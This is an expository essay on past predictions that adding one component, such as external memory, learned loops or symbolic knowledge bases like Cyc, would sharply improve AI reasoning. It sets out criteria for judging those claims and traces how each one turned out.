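# Predictions that one architectural addition would unlock much stronger AI reasoning, and how they turned out

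## What these predictions claim and how they can be checked

Since the 1980s, researchers, company founders and forecasters have repeatedly argued that artificial intelligence lacks one component, and that adding it would make machines much better at reasoning. The candidates have included a memory that a system can write to, a loop that gives it more steps on a hard problem, a module that follows the rules of logic, and software that lets a language model plan and use tools. These predictions are part of a longer history in which AI has swung several times since the 1950s between optimism with heavy investment and disappointment with shrinking budgets. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributes these swings partly to how little anyone understands about the nature of intelligence. If intelligence is so poorly understood, it is also hard to identify which component a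 system is missing.

### How the systems work

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes a single layer as x ↦ σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of input numbers, W and b hold the weights, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The largest networks have trillions of weights. A training program sets them by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring its error as a single number, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy, which cites the annual international AI safety report.

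A language model is a network that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Before 2017, the strongest language models were mostly recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time, applying the same weights at every step, and carries forward a running summary that must hold any information it will use later. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the summary is kept at each step.

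Attention avoids this compression. For each token, the network computes a matching score against the other tokens available to it, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses those shares to weight the information it blends from each position. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and most leading language models still use it. It drops the recurrence and alternates attention layers with ordinary ones.

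A transformer with 80 layers performs only 80 rounds of calculation before it produces a token, whether that token completes a common phrase or answers a hard arithmetic problem. A system's serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another before an output appears, and many proposed additions are meant to increase it. Chain of thought increases it without changing the network. The model writes out intermediate steps as text and reads them back, so each written token adds another pass through the layers.

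Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as standardised tests on a fixed set of tasks. Scores are usually percentages, so a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 20 percentage points.

### The claim and its three parts

These predictions claim that a system fails at reasoning because it lacks a particular component, and that adding the component will make performance jump. Each contains a diagnosis (the missing component causes the failure), a remedy (adding it fixes the failure) and a forecast (performance will improve by a certain amount by a certain date). Any one of these can be right while the others are wrong. For example, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and that agents need to keep learning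 from their own experience. One can accept this diagnosis and still doubt that any particular method will provide such learning, or that scores will jump if it does.

A prediction can correctly identify a limitation but propose an unnecessary fix. For example, a researcher in 2018 might have concluded that fixed depth holds transformers back and proposed adding a loop inside the network. Fixed depth does limit what a transformer can compute in one pass, but chain of thought supplies the extra serial steps in text, without that loop.

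A forecast can also come true for reasons unrelated to C. If scores rise sharply in the predicted year because developers trained on ten times the data, the forecaster has the date right but no evidence about C. Anyone who checks only the date will wrongly credit C for the improvement.

### Four places a gain can come from

An architectural addition is a new component or a new pattern of connections in a model or system. A gain that looks architectural may really come from the training method, which sets the model's weights. Reinforcement learning, for instance, scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, which can change a network's abilities a great deal without adding a component. The gain may also come from scale, meaning more parameters, more data, more training compute, or more calculation per question after training. A third possible source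 is scaffolding (or a harness), which is ordinary software around the model that prompts it, stores notes, calls tools and feeds results back. If the claimed addition is itself scaffolding, the gain may instead come from a better model.

In practice these changes arrive together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a new component in a model released two years after its predecessor comes with about 17 times the compute.

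Gains from better-tuned training settings can be mistaken for gains from a new architecture. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) cites a study by Melis and colleagues, who re-examined a series of published improvements credited to new network designs and found that they came from better tuning. With equal tuning, plain LSTMs, hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

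By contrast, *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) reports that, in experiments AI agents proposed for detecting vehicle collisions, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores and tuning only 6%. This is weaker support for any one component because the winning design differed on a second collision dataset, and because "architecture" included the choice among ready-made vision networks, which differ in their earlier training as well as in their parts.

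Scaffolding and training are also partly interchangeable, because developers can try to train a scaffold's benefit into the model. In the experiments in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), models that learned from a scaffolded teacher of the same size performed worse than the teacher. The gap narrowed or closed with larger students, longer chains of thought and simpler scaffolds. So a scaffold can improve a model's performance even if a larger model wouldn't need it.

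A hypothetical example shows how gains from extra computation can be mistaken for gains from a new module. A laboratory has a model that solves 40% of 1,000 logic puzzles. It adds a planning module and retrains the model, which then solves 60%. The laboratory credits the module with the 20-point gain. But the module makes the network run its layers four times per puzzle, and the laboratory also trained the new version four times as long. A second team trains the old model four times as long without the module, gives it four attempts per puzzle, and uses the most common answer. The old model then solves 57%. Extra computation therefore accounts for 17 of the 20 points, and the module for three. With 1,000 puzzles, chance alone typically moves the difference between two such scores by about two points, so the module may not have helped at all.

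The second team ran a matched-compute comparison, in which both models get the same amount of computation and differ only in the added component. Gundlach and colleagues use another measure of a module's benefit, compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the old design's training budget must grow for it to match the new one. If the old model needs 1.3 times the budget to match the new model's 60%, the module has a gain of 1.3.

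Published cases look much like the invented one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that voting over 1,000 samples accounts for 10.75 points of one small looping network's score. Comparisons between designs are also seldom fully matched. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes replacing a much-publicised new design with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters. The transformer came within about 5 points, but the new design used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

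### What counts as a sharp jump

Scores were already rising, so a higher score alone does not show a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in the history of technology, measures them in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new invention has now raised it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so it came 95 years early. AI Impacts calls a jump of more than ten years a moderate discontinuity and one of a hundred years or more a large one.

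This is a demanding standard. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many researchers regard as the start of the deep-learning boom, falls short of a ten-year jump, although the comparison rests on only two earlier years of competition results. Computer chess shows no ten-year jump between 1984 and 2018 either. A lower threshold is more useful for a field that moves as fast as AI. AI companies have had to choose a threshold to define when AI is speeding up its own development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes Anthropic's, which is double the rate of progress otherwise expected, and gives another of five times the trend for at least three months. Both compare progress with a baseline, and a claim about a new component should do the same.

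A sharp jump means progress well above the earlier trend on several tests, since developers can aim at a single benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. It did not speed up on the fourth, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools. The speed-up on the other three took two forms, a one-time step up in level and a trend about two to three times as steep afterwards. On a composite index of many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. This clearly counts as a sharp jump, but its cause is less clear because heavier reinforcement learning, more calculation per answer and the written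 reasoning itself all arrived within a few months of each other.

Recent jumps are also hard to detect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a method for putting many benchmarks on one scale. In simulations with this method, a doubling of the pace of progress became detectable about three months after it began. Judgments about a component that first appeared this autumn must therefore be provisional.

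### Five questions and five verdicts

The same questions apply to every claim, old or new.

1. Did the prediction name a size and a date? "AI needs memory" can survive any result. "Reasoning" is a slippery target too: it resembles what Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, called a suitcase word, one that packs several meanings together. A forecaster who never says which tasks should improve can always point to some that did.

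2. Did both systems get the same resources? That means parameters, data, training compute, calculation per question and tuning effort. Matching one of these can leave the others wide open.

3. Did an ablation credit the component? An ablation removes one component to see how much of the result depended on it. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that researchers often propose many changes at once without this check, when a single change may be doing the work. They also warn that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. A system built around a part may collapse without it even though a different system would never have needed it.

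4. Did the gain carry over to other tasks and to larger scale? Small tests usually flatter a new idea, but they can undersell one as well. Gundlach and colleagues found that their LSTM needed 7.9 times the compute of a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times to reach a stricter one. A trial that stopped at the modest level would have missed most of the advantage.

5. Did leading systems adopt it? Developers who spend fortunes on training have every reason to use a part that works. Still, adoption is rough evidence. Companies keep designs secret, and a good idea may lose out because it runs slowly on existing chips.

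The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held up | Performance jumped by roughly the promised amount, roughly on time, and the component was the main cause |
| Gain real but narrow or small | The component helps under fair comparison, but only on some tasks or by much less than promised |
| Gain real but from another cause | Performance rose, mostly because of training, scaffolding, scale or tuning |
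| Idea returned later in another form | The original component faded, but later systems do the same job by different means |
| Unresolved | The date has not come, or nobody has run the comparison that would settle it |

The verdict applies to the claim, not the component. In the invented case, the planning module may well add three points and be worth keeping. But the announced gain was 20 points, and 17 of them had another source, so the claim belongs in the third row.

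### Which claims people remember, and who made them

Famous claims are a poor sample of all claims. People remember the transformer because it worked and a few grand projects because they failed publicly, but they forget hundreds of modest proposals. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) observes that conference papers often take the form of wins on some benchmark, so modules that lost mostly go unpublished. A success rate from well-known cases is therefore not a reliable estimate of the base rate, the share of comparable past claims that held up.

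AI Impacts ran into the same difficulty. Its researchers picked 38 technological trends partly because they looked likely to contain jumps, and they treat their counts as a loose upper limit. They found large, clear-cut jumps in 32% of the trends, but at only 1.4% of new data points. A prediction that one particular component will bring a jump is a claim about a single data point, so the 1.4% rate is the relevant comparison. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that large jumps are more likely in AI than in technology generally, where they are very rare, though it considers the question open.

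The other bias is to blame authors for claims that other people made. A team that reports a gain on short sorting exercises or small grid puzzles has claimed a gain only on those tasks. If an investor or a newspaper then announces that machines will soon reason like people, the failure of that prediction should not count against the team. The inventors themselves often promised rather little, so each case needs a record of who promised what, in which words and by when.

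## Memory modules and learned loops, 2014 to 2019

In October 2014, two groups, one at Google DeepMind and one at Facebook, proposed similar ways to overcome the limited running summary of LSTMs. Both added an external memory, a store outside the network's weights that the network can write to and read from. DeepMind's researchers compared neural networks with ordinary computers. A computer keeps its processor and memory separate, so it can take on more storage without a new program and run the same procedure on any data by reading from a different address. A neural network uses the same weights and activity for both processing and memory.

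### The Neural Turing Machine

In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) connected a network, which they called the controller, to a memory matrix. The matrix is a table of N slots, each holding a list of M numbers.

A controller that reads from only one memory slot at a time is hard to train. Training adjusts each weight according to how the error changes when that weight changes slightly. This doesn't work when the controller picks a single slot, because a slight change in a weight either leaves the choice the same or switches it to another slot. So the controller reads from every slot at once, taking more from some than from others. Reading by content takes four steps.

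1. The controller produces a key k, a list of M numbers that resembles what it is looking for, and a strength β, which sets how picky the search is.
2. The machine compares the key with each slot Mᵢ by cosine similarity, K(k, Mᵢ) = k·Mᵢ / (|k||Mᵢ|). This equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
3. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to one: wᵢ = exp(βK(k, Mᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(βK(k, Mⱼ)).
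4. The result of the read is the weighted sum r = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ.

Suppose three slots hold (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the controller produces the key (1, 0) with strength 5. The similarities are 1, 0 and 0.6. Multiplying by 5 and taking exponentials gives 148.4, 1 and 20.1, and dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.876, 0.006 and 0.118. The read returns about (0.95, 0.10), which is close to the content of the first slot, with a small contribution from the third. At strength 1 the weights would be 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, and the read would return a more even mixture of all three.

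Writing works the same way, with an erase followed by an add: Mᵢ ← Mᵢ(1 − wᵢe) + wᵢa. Here wᵢ is the write weight for slot i, e is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that sets how much to erase, a is the new content, and the multiplication is entry by entry. If a slot holds 4, its write weight is 0.9, the erase value is 1, and the new value is 10, then the slot ends up at 4 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4. Slots with a weight near zero hardly change.

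Content lookup is awkward for stepping through a list, since the next item may have no distinctive content to search for. The controller can therefore also reuse its weights from the previous step, shifted by one slot. Repeated shifting blurs the weights, so the controller sharpens them again.

Graves and colleagues compared the Neural Turing Machine with an LSTM on small algorithmic exercises. In the copying exercise, they trained both on sequences of up to 20 random eight-bit patterns, then tested them on longer ones. The LSTM broke down soon after length 20. The Neural Turing Machine copied sequences of 50 with very few mistakes, but at 120 it duplicated one pattern, which shifted all the later ones by one place. Its memory use looked like a program a person might write, which stores each item in the next slot, returns to the start and reads the slots in order. In a recall exercise, the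 network saw a list of items, then one of those items again, and had to produce the item that followed it. The version with the simplest controller, trained on lists of at most six items, was nearly perfect on lists of twelve.

In the sorting test, the network received 20 patterns with random priorities and had to return the top 16 in order. The Neural Turing Machine clearly beat the LSTM, although the version with the simplest controller needed eight sets of read and write operations running in parallel. When the machine had to repeat a sequence more times than in training, it kept copying but miscounted the repetitions and failed to stop at the right point. Its advantage over the LSTM was small on a task that required predicting bits from running statistics.

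### Memory Networks and the bAbI questions

Facebook's researchers worked on language from the start. *Memory Networks* (Weston, Chopra and Bordes, 2014) described a system with four parts, which convert the input, update the memory, look up what is relevant, and word the answer. The basic version stores each sentence in the next free memory slot. Given a short story and the question "Where is the milk now?", the system first finds the sentence that best matches the question, "Joe left the milk". It then searches again using both the question and that sentence, finds "Joe travelled to the office", and answers "office".

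"Memory Networks" tested its model on stories from a simulated world of four characters, three objects and five rooms. On the hardest setting, the Memory Network answered 99.9% of questions correctly, compared with 29.0% for an LSTM. Its accuracy fell to 44.4% when it was limited to one memory lookup instead of two.

The comparison with the LSTM wasn't fair, though, because Weston and colleagues told the Memory Network during training which sentences supported each answer, and an LSTM can't easily use such hints. Results on bAbI, a set of 20 question types, showed how much the hints mattered. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) published bAbI in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* to test separate skills such as counting, deduction and finding a path. One deduction item states that sheep are afraid of wolves and that Gertrude is a sheep, then asks what Gertrude is afraid of. Weston,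 Bordes and colleagues set the pass mark for each type at 95% accuracy, a threshold they call arbitrary.

*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) removed the need for hints by replacing the all-or-nothing lookup with a softmax, much as in the Neural Turing Machine. Its results with 10,000 training questions per type, and a later DeepMind result, show how much the change helped.

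| System | Mean bAbI error | Types failed, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 36.4% | 16 |
| Memory Network without hints | 39.2% | 17 |
| Memory Network with hints | 3.2% | 2 |
| End-to-end memory network, no hints, best version | 4.2% | 3 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer, best of 20 runs | 3.8% | 2 |

Without hints, the original Memory Network did slightly worse than the LSTM, so having a memory was not enough. Performance improved once the network could learn from answers alone where to look, and it improved further with repeated lookups. For versions trained on all 20 types together, Sukhbaatar and colleagues report an error of 24.5% with one lookup, 10.9% with two and 7.9% with three. Claims like these need this kind of ablation, and the result supports repeated lookups as the cause of the gain.

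They also tested their network on ordinary text, which few of these studies did. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. On a standard collection of news text, the memory network reached 111, against 115 for the best recurrent networks. On text from Wikipedia, it reached 147, against 154 for an LSTM. These are improvements of about 4%, whereas the same memory component had cut errors on toy stories by a factor of nearly nine.

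### The Differentiable Neural Computer

DeepMind's second design received the most publicity. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (*Nature*, 2016), Graves, Wayne and colleagues set out to fix three faults of the Neural Turing Machine. It couldn't prevent stored blocks from overlapping, it couldn't free a slot for reuse, and it lost track of the order of its writes when it jumped to another part of memory.

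The Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for each memory slot. It favours slots with low usage when writing, and can lower a slot's usage after reading it. It also keeps a table of links, in which the entry for slots i and j is near 1 if the DNC wrote to i directly after j. Multiplying the current read weights by this table moves the focus to the slot written next, and multiplying by the table's transpose moves it to the slot written before.

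The main tests used graphs, which are networks of points joined by labelled connections. Graves and colleagues trained the DNC on random graphs, each presented as a shuffled list of triples (from, to, connection), and then tested it without further training on two specific graphs. The first was a map of interchange stations in central London with 84 connections. Given a starting station and a series of seven lines to follow, the DNC named the whole route correctly 98.8% of the time. It found the shortest route between stations four stops apart 55.3% of the time. The second was an invented family tree with 54 connections, where the DNC found relatives such as a maternal great-uncle with 81.8% accuracy.

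The best LSTM found in an extensive search of settings never got past the first and easiest lesson of the route-following course. It averaged 37% on that lesson after almost two million examples, whereas the DNC averaged 98.8% on the last lesson after about one million. The DNC's controller was itself an LSTM, so this very large gap comes close to measuring the effect of the memory alone.

The tests may not have measured reasoning in any broad sense. A few lines of conventional code can find every shortest route on such a map, while the DNC found just over half, even though the experimenters restricted its answers to connections that exist. It also needed a curriculum of gradually harder lessons in every experiment except bAbI, and its largest memory had 512 slots.

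### What the authors and the press expected

The inventors mostly made modest claims. In 2014 Graves and colleagues called their results preliminary and said that their machine could infer simple algorithms from examples. Weston and colleagues wrote in 2015 that a system could solve all 20 types of bAbI task without being close to full reasoning, and that the tasks were no substitute for real data.

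The *Nature* paper went further, describing the DNC as able to solve structured tasks that are "inaccessible to neural networks without external read–write memory". It expressed hope that the memory could be scaled to thousands or millions of slots and that the DNC could be used for language and scene understanding, but gave no date or expected size of gain. In a post for the public, *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and Graves (2016) presented the work as an early step towards networks that "think slowly".

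Journalists made the bigger forecasts. In 2014 Softpedia called the Neural Turing Machine "one big step" towards the final goal of creating artificial intelligence. In 2016 The Next Web wrote "That's huge" about the DNC in *DeepMind's new computer can learn from its own memory*, reasoning that future AI might answer questions without being taught every possible answer.

Scientists whom IEEE Spectrum interviewed were less enthusiastic. Jay McClelland, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who had reviewed the paper for *Nature*, compared the DNC to the papyrus on which Euclid wrote, which was useful but not the source of his insight. The remark that has held up best came from Herbert Jaeger, a computer scientist in Bremen, who called the DNC a "passing snapshot" in a fast-moving sequence of dozens of designs.

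### Trouble in use

The published scores were hard to reproduce, partly because they were the best of many attempts. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had noticed that their network sometimes failed badly depending on its random starting weights, so they trained it ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. The DNC's 3.8% error rate on bAbI came from the best of 20 runs. The average was 16.7%, which is worse than the average for simpler memory networks that came soon after.

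The Neural Turing Machine caused similar problems. Mark Collier and Joeran Beel reported in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) that public implementations either trained unstably or failed to match the original results. Their own version worked on three of the original tasks, and they found that the memory's initial contents, a seemingly minor choice, were crucial.

Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, wrote of the DNC that "it is hard to apply this model to new tasks". Their more robust version varied less from run to run and set a new record on bAbI. *The Kanerva Machine* (2018), which presents a rival memory design, reports that even with its best settings the DNC trained more slowly than the new model, was more sensitive to random initialization and levelled off at a higher error on a task of storing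 and retrieving images. Papers tend to favor the designs they propose, but this result agrees with what sympathetic users of the DNC found.

Some of the faults were fixable. *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019) reports that changes to how the DNC searches and frees its memory slots cut its mean bAbI error by 43%. The paper adds that the aim was not to beat the best scores. Other designs then held those, including DeepMind's own Relation Network of 2017, which has no writable memory. It compares the sentences of a story in pairs and adds up the results, and it passed 18 of the 20 task types, as many as the best DNC.

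By then bAbI looked like a poor test of reasoning. Its simulator had about 150 words, four characters and a handful of rooms, and it built sentences from templates, so a network could do well by learning the templates. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton showed that a model given the story but not the question got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks.

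The benchmark's makers also misjudged what was missing. Weston and colleagues found that their network couldn't learn path-finding even from 10,000 examples, and suggested that it needed a general search algorithm. Sukhbaatar and colleagues soon cut the path-finding error to 2.3% by making their network larger and setting negative numbers to zero after each lookup. bAbI's paths are only two steps long, so the task may not have required search.

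Memory modules still helped on some tasks. *MEMO* (2020) reported that its new memory network was the only design tested that could solve the long versions of two tasks, one linking separately stored facts and one tracing routes through graphs. Gains continued on tests like these but didn't carry over to general language systems, and no leading language model adopted a DNC.

### How attention took over the reading

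Soft lookup was the part of these machines that survived, and it came into widespread use through translation. Early neural translators compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before producing the first translated word, and they did badly on long sentences. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, the same kind of soft lookup, to a recurrent translation network, which applied it across the original sentence before producing each new word.

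Weston and colleagues noted in 2014 that the translation method could be viewed as a Memory Network whose memory reaches back only one sentence. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built a network that reads its memory in nearly the same way as the translation method. Each stored sentence has two lists of numbers, mᵢ for matching and cᵢ for content. Given a question represented by u, a lookup computes pᵢ = softmax(u·mᵢ) and returns o = Σᵢ pᵢcᵢ. The next lookup uses u + o in place of u.

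The transformer of 2017 uses almost the same formula. It renames u, mᵢ and cᵢ as query, key and value, and divides each matching score by a constant to keep the numbers in a good range. The larger change is that every token has its own queries, whereas a memory network matches a single question against the story. Each layer compares every token with the others several times in parallel, using new queries, keys and values. The transformer also removes the recurrent network to which attention had been added.

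The transformer has no equivalent of the Neural Turing Machine's write operation, which can erase or overwrite a memory slot. Each transformer layer computes a new list of numbers for every token, and the store of keys and values gets longer as the text grows.

Dropping the write made training much better suited to graphics chips. A DNC must finish one step before it can begin the next, because what it reads depends on what it has just written, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once during training. *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues that introduced the transformer, promoted the design for better translation and faster training, not as a way to unlock reasoning. It reported 28.4 points on a standard English-to-German test that scores overlap with human translations, over two points better than any earlier system, after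 three and a half days of training on eight chips.

In 2018, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google and the University of Amsterdam trained a standard transformer on all 20 bAbI task types. Its mean error was about 22%, worse than the DNC's average. Anyone using bAbI that year to pick the architecture most likely to lead to strong reasoning would have rejected the transformer, even though it was the architecture that later did so.

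### The first learned loops

The other addition proposed in these years was a way for a recurrent network to learn how much calculation to do on each input. An ordinary recurrent network does the same amount on every input, easy or hard. Alex Graves, the lead author of both DeepMind memory papers, proposed the change in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016).

In this method the network may update its internal state several times before moving on to the next input. Each update produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and the network stops once the running total reaches 0.99. If the values are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, it stops after the third update. The final state is a weighted average of the three states, with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The last weight is 0.6 rather than 0.7 so that the weights add up to one. Like the soft read, this blending lets the training program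 adjust the halting values smoothly. Training also adds a penalty, which is the number of updates plus the last weight, here 3 + 0.6, all multiplied by a constant that the experimenter chooses. Without the penalty, training would do little to favor stopping early.

Adaptive time greatly improved results on small algorithmic problems. On parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones, a network with a single update per input got almost 40% wrong, where guessing gets 50% wrong. With adaptive time and a low penalty, the error fell below 5%. Results on logic exercises, addition and sorting improved too. Prediction of the next character in Wikipedia text barely improved, although the network spent more updates at the starts of words and sentences, where the text is harder to predict.

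This leaves open whether the adaptive part mattered. In 2018 Daniel Fojo, Víctor Campos and Xavier Giró-i-Nieto tested a control network that repeats its update a fixed number of times. It did as well as the adaptive version on the tasks they chose. The gain seems to have come from the extra serial depth, with little added by the learned stopping rule.

Later in 2018, Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer. Looped transformers pass their internal state through the same layers several times before producing a word. The Universal Transformer repeats one layer instead of stacking layers with separate weights, and one version applies Graves's halting rule to each token separately. On bAbI, its error was about 0.3%, compared with 22% for the standard transformer, and it passed all 20 task types.

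The Universal Transformer did better than the standard transformer on longer algorithmic tasks, but it did not learn addition. Dehghani and colleagues trained both models on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 400 to see whether they had learned a general procedure. When copying, the Universal Transformer got 91% of the symbols right, compared with 53% for the standard transformer, but only 35% of its copies were entirely correct. When adding, it got 34% of the symbols right, compared with 7% for the standard transformer, but only 2% of its sums were entirely correct.

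On English-to-German translation, the Universal Transformer scored 0.9 points above a standard transformer with about the same number of parameters. Matching parameters favors a looped model because it uses the same weights repeatedly. A layer with as many weights as six ordinary layers, run six times, does roughly six times as much arithmetic as those six layers. A comparison at equal compute might have reduced or removed the difference.

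The computation that loops require largely explains why the large models of 2018 and 2019 did without them. Sharing weights saves storage, but every pass through the layer still takes the full amount of computation, so developers could give each pass its own weights and get a network with more capacity for the same computation. Letting each token stop at a different time also saves less than expected, because chips work fastest when they do the same thing to every token in a batch. Developers also had an easier way to improve their models, which was to make them larger. OpenAI's GPT-2, a nearly standard transformer, reached 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 and got better as it grew. Google's ALBERT did share one set of weights across all its layers that year, mainly to make the model smaller, and lost some accuracy as a result.

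### Verdicts as of 2019

The verdict on memory is that the idea returned in another form. The memory papers were right that relying on a single running summary held recurrent networks back, but only half right about the remedy. Soft reading by content became the core of the transformer, while the learned erase-and-add write remained confined to research. The forecast included no date or size of improvement, and the claim that structured tasks were out of reach without a read-write memory was too strong, since the Relation Network and the Universal Transformer handled bAbI without one. The DNC alone would earn a lower grade because its gain was real but narrow.

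Writing to memory has since returned in a simpler form. As of December 2026, AI agents mostly remember through long contexts (the text a model can read at once), summaries that the model writes when the context fills up, and notes in ordinary files. A file edit is all-or-nothing, which the designers of 2014 had to avoid. This is not a problem now because the model has already learned to read and write text, and nobody needs to pass a training signal through the file.

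Loops fall in the category "gain real but narrow or small". They helped a great deal on parity, copying and bAbI, a little on translation, and hardly at all on predicting ordinary text. The control with a fixed number of repeats suggests that extra serial depth caused the gains, so the diagnosis may have been better than the 2019 results suggest. As of 2019, nobody had tested a loop at the scale where its advocates would later expect it to help. Looped language models reappeared in 2025 with far larger training budgets.

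## Symbolic hybrids, from common-sense databases to machine-checked mathematics

Memory modules and loops changed the inside of a neural network, but advocates of symbolic AI have looked elsewhere for the missing component. A symbolic program applies explicit rules to explicit statements, as algebra software does, so a person can read every step. In the 1980s some leading researchers thought machines lacked everyday knowledge and that people would have to type it in. Since about 2018 advocates have usually claimed that neural networks lack symbolic machinery and that reliable reasoning needs a neuro-symbolic hybrid, which joins a network to explicit rules, logic, search or a proof checker.

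### Cyc, a prediction with a date

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. His earlier programs had found some new mathematical ideas and then stalled, which he blamed on how little knowledge they started with. The expert systems of the time had a related weakness. They applied hand-written rules to one narrow field, such as medical diagnosis, and failed outside it. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives the hypothetical example of a skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in an old car with reddish spots.

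Their remedy was a database of what everybody knows, such as the fact that water flows downhill. They even proposed that intelligence needed only more knowledge, with no reasoning methods beyond the familiar ones. Staff would enter knowledge by hand until the system could gain it faster by reading. Once it had read what humanity knows, it would do its own research. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected the hand-entry stage to take under a million frames (records of one concept and its properties), about 200 person-years, $50 million and roughly a decade. One basis for the million was Marvin Minsky's estimate that people store four lasting memories an hour while growing up, which comes to 800,000 over the 200,000 hours before age 21. They expected the reading stage to take about another decade and produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge.

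Two years later, when Cyc held about half a million entries, Lenat (1989) predicted in *When Will Machines Learn?* that it would hold about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected, it would be cheaper to let the system learn mostly on its own from online texts. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the question in his title was September 1, 1994. Few claims in this field are as easy to check, because this one names a component, a size, a date and an observable event.

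Cyc reasons by formal proof. In an example from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether that person is smiling. One of the rules in the database is

∀x ∀y (Person(x) ∧ Parent(x, y) → Loves(x, y)),

which reads "for any x and y, if x is a person and a parent of y, then x loves y". Cyc assumes for the sake of argument that the person is not smiling, and then combines its rules two at a time. A daughter is a child, so the person loves her. A first step is an achievement, the achievement of someone you love makes you happy, and happy people smile. This contradicts the assumption, so Cyc concludes that the person is smiling, and the chain of steps doubles as the explanation.

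Each of those rules has exceptions, so a conclusion can follow logically from them and still be wrong, and the risk grows with the length of the chain. If six rules each hold 95% of the time, independently, all six hold about 74% of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. Even at 99% per step, all hundred steps would hold only about 37% of the time. Cyc reduces this risk by weighing arguments for and against each answer.

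The crossover didn't come by the predicted date. In November 1995, Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the project had taken a person-century of work and produced about a million axioms, and that it was still moving towards the point where learning by reading could begin. He had forecast fifty times as many, but the team had changed the language in which it wrote its facts, so the two counts aren't quite comparable. He also called the exact count a red herring, which is partly fair because one general rule can replace millions of specific ones. In 2001 he forecast 100 million assertions by 2007, with volunteers on the internet entering many of them.

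MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people selling Cyc still interviewed experts and went through a client's documents to prepare it for each new job. By 2023 the database held tens of millions of hand-written assertions and had taken 2,000 person-years, ten times the original estimate for the hand-entry stage. Software had sped up the typing, but a person still checked every axiom. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million and finds no evidence that the system ever showed general intelligence. Few outsiders adopted Cyc, and *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this may be because it was a closed system.

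Cyc's reasoning also ran into trouble. Its language can express nearly anything that English can, which makes general proof search extremely slow. Lenat and Marcus report in a footnote that the team quietly switched off the general theorem prover about ten years before they wrote, after more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and timed out. Cyc got its speed from more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners. One stores every chain of "is located in" ahead of time, so Cyc can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way without proving it. This fits poorly with the 1987 idea that familiar methods of reasoning would be enough.

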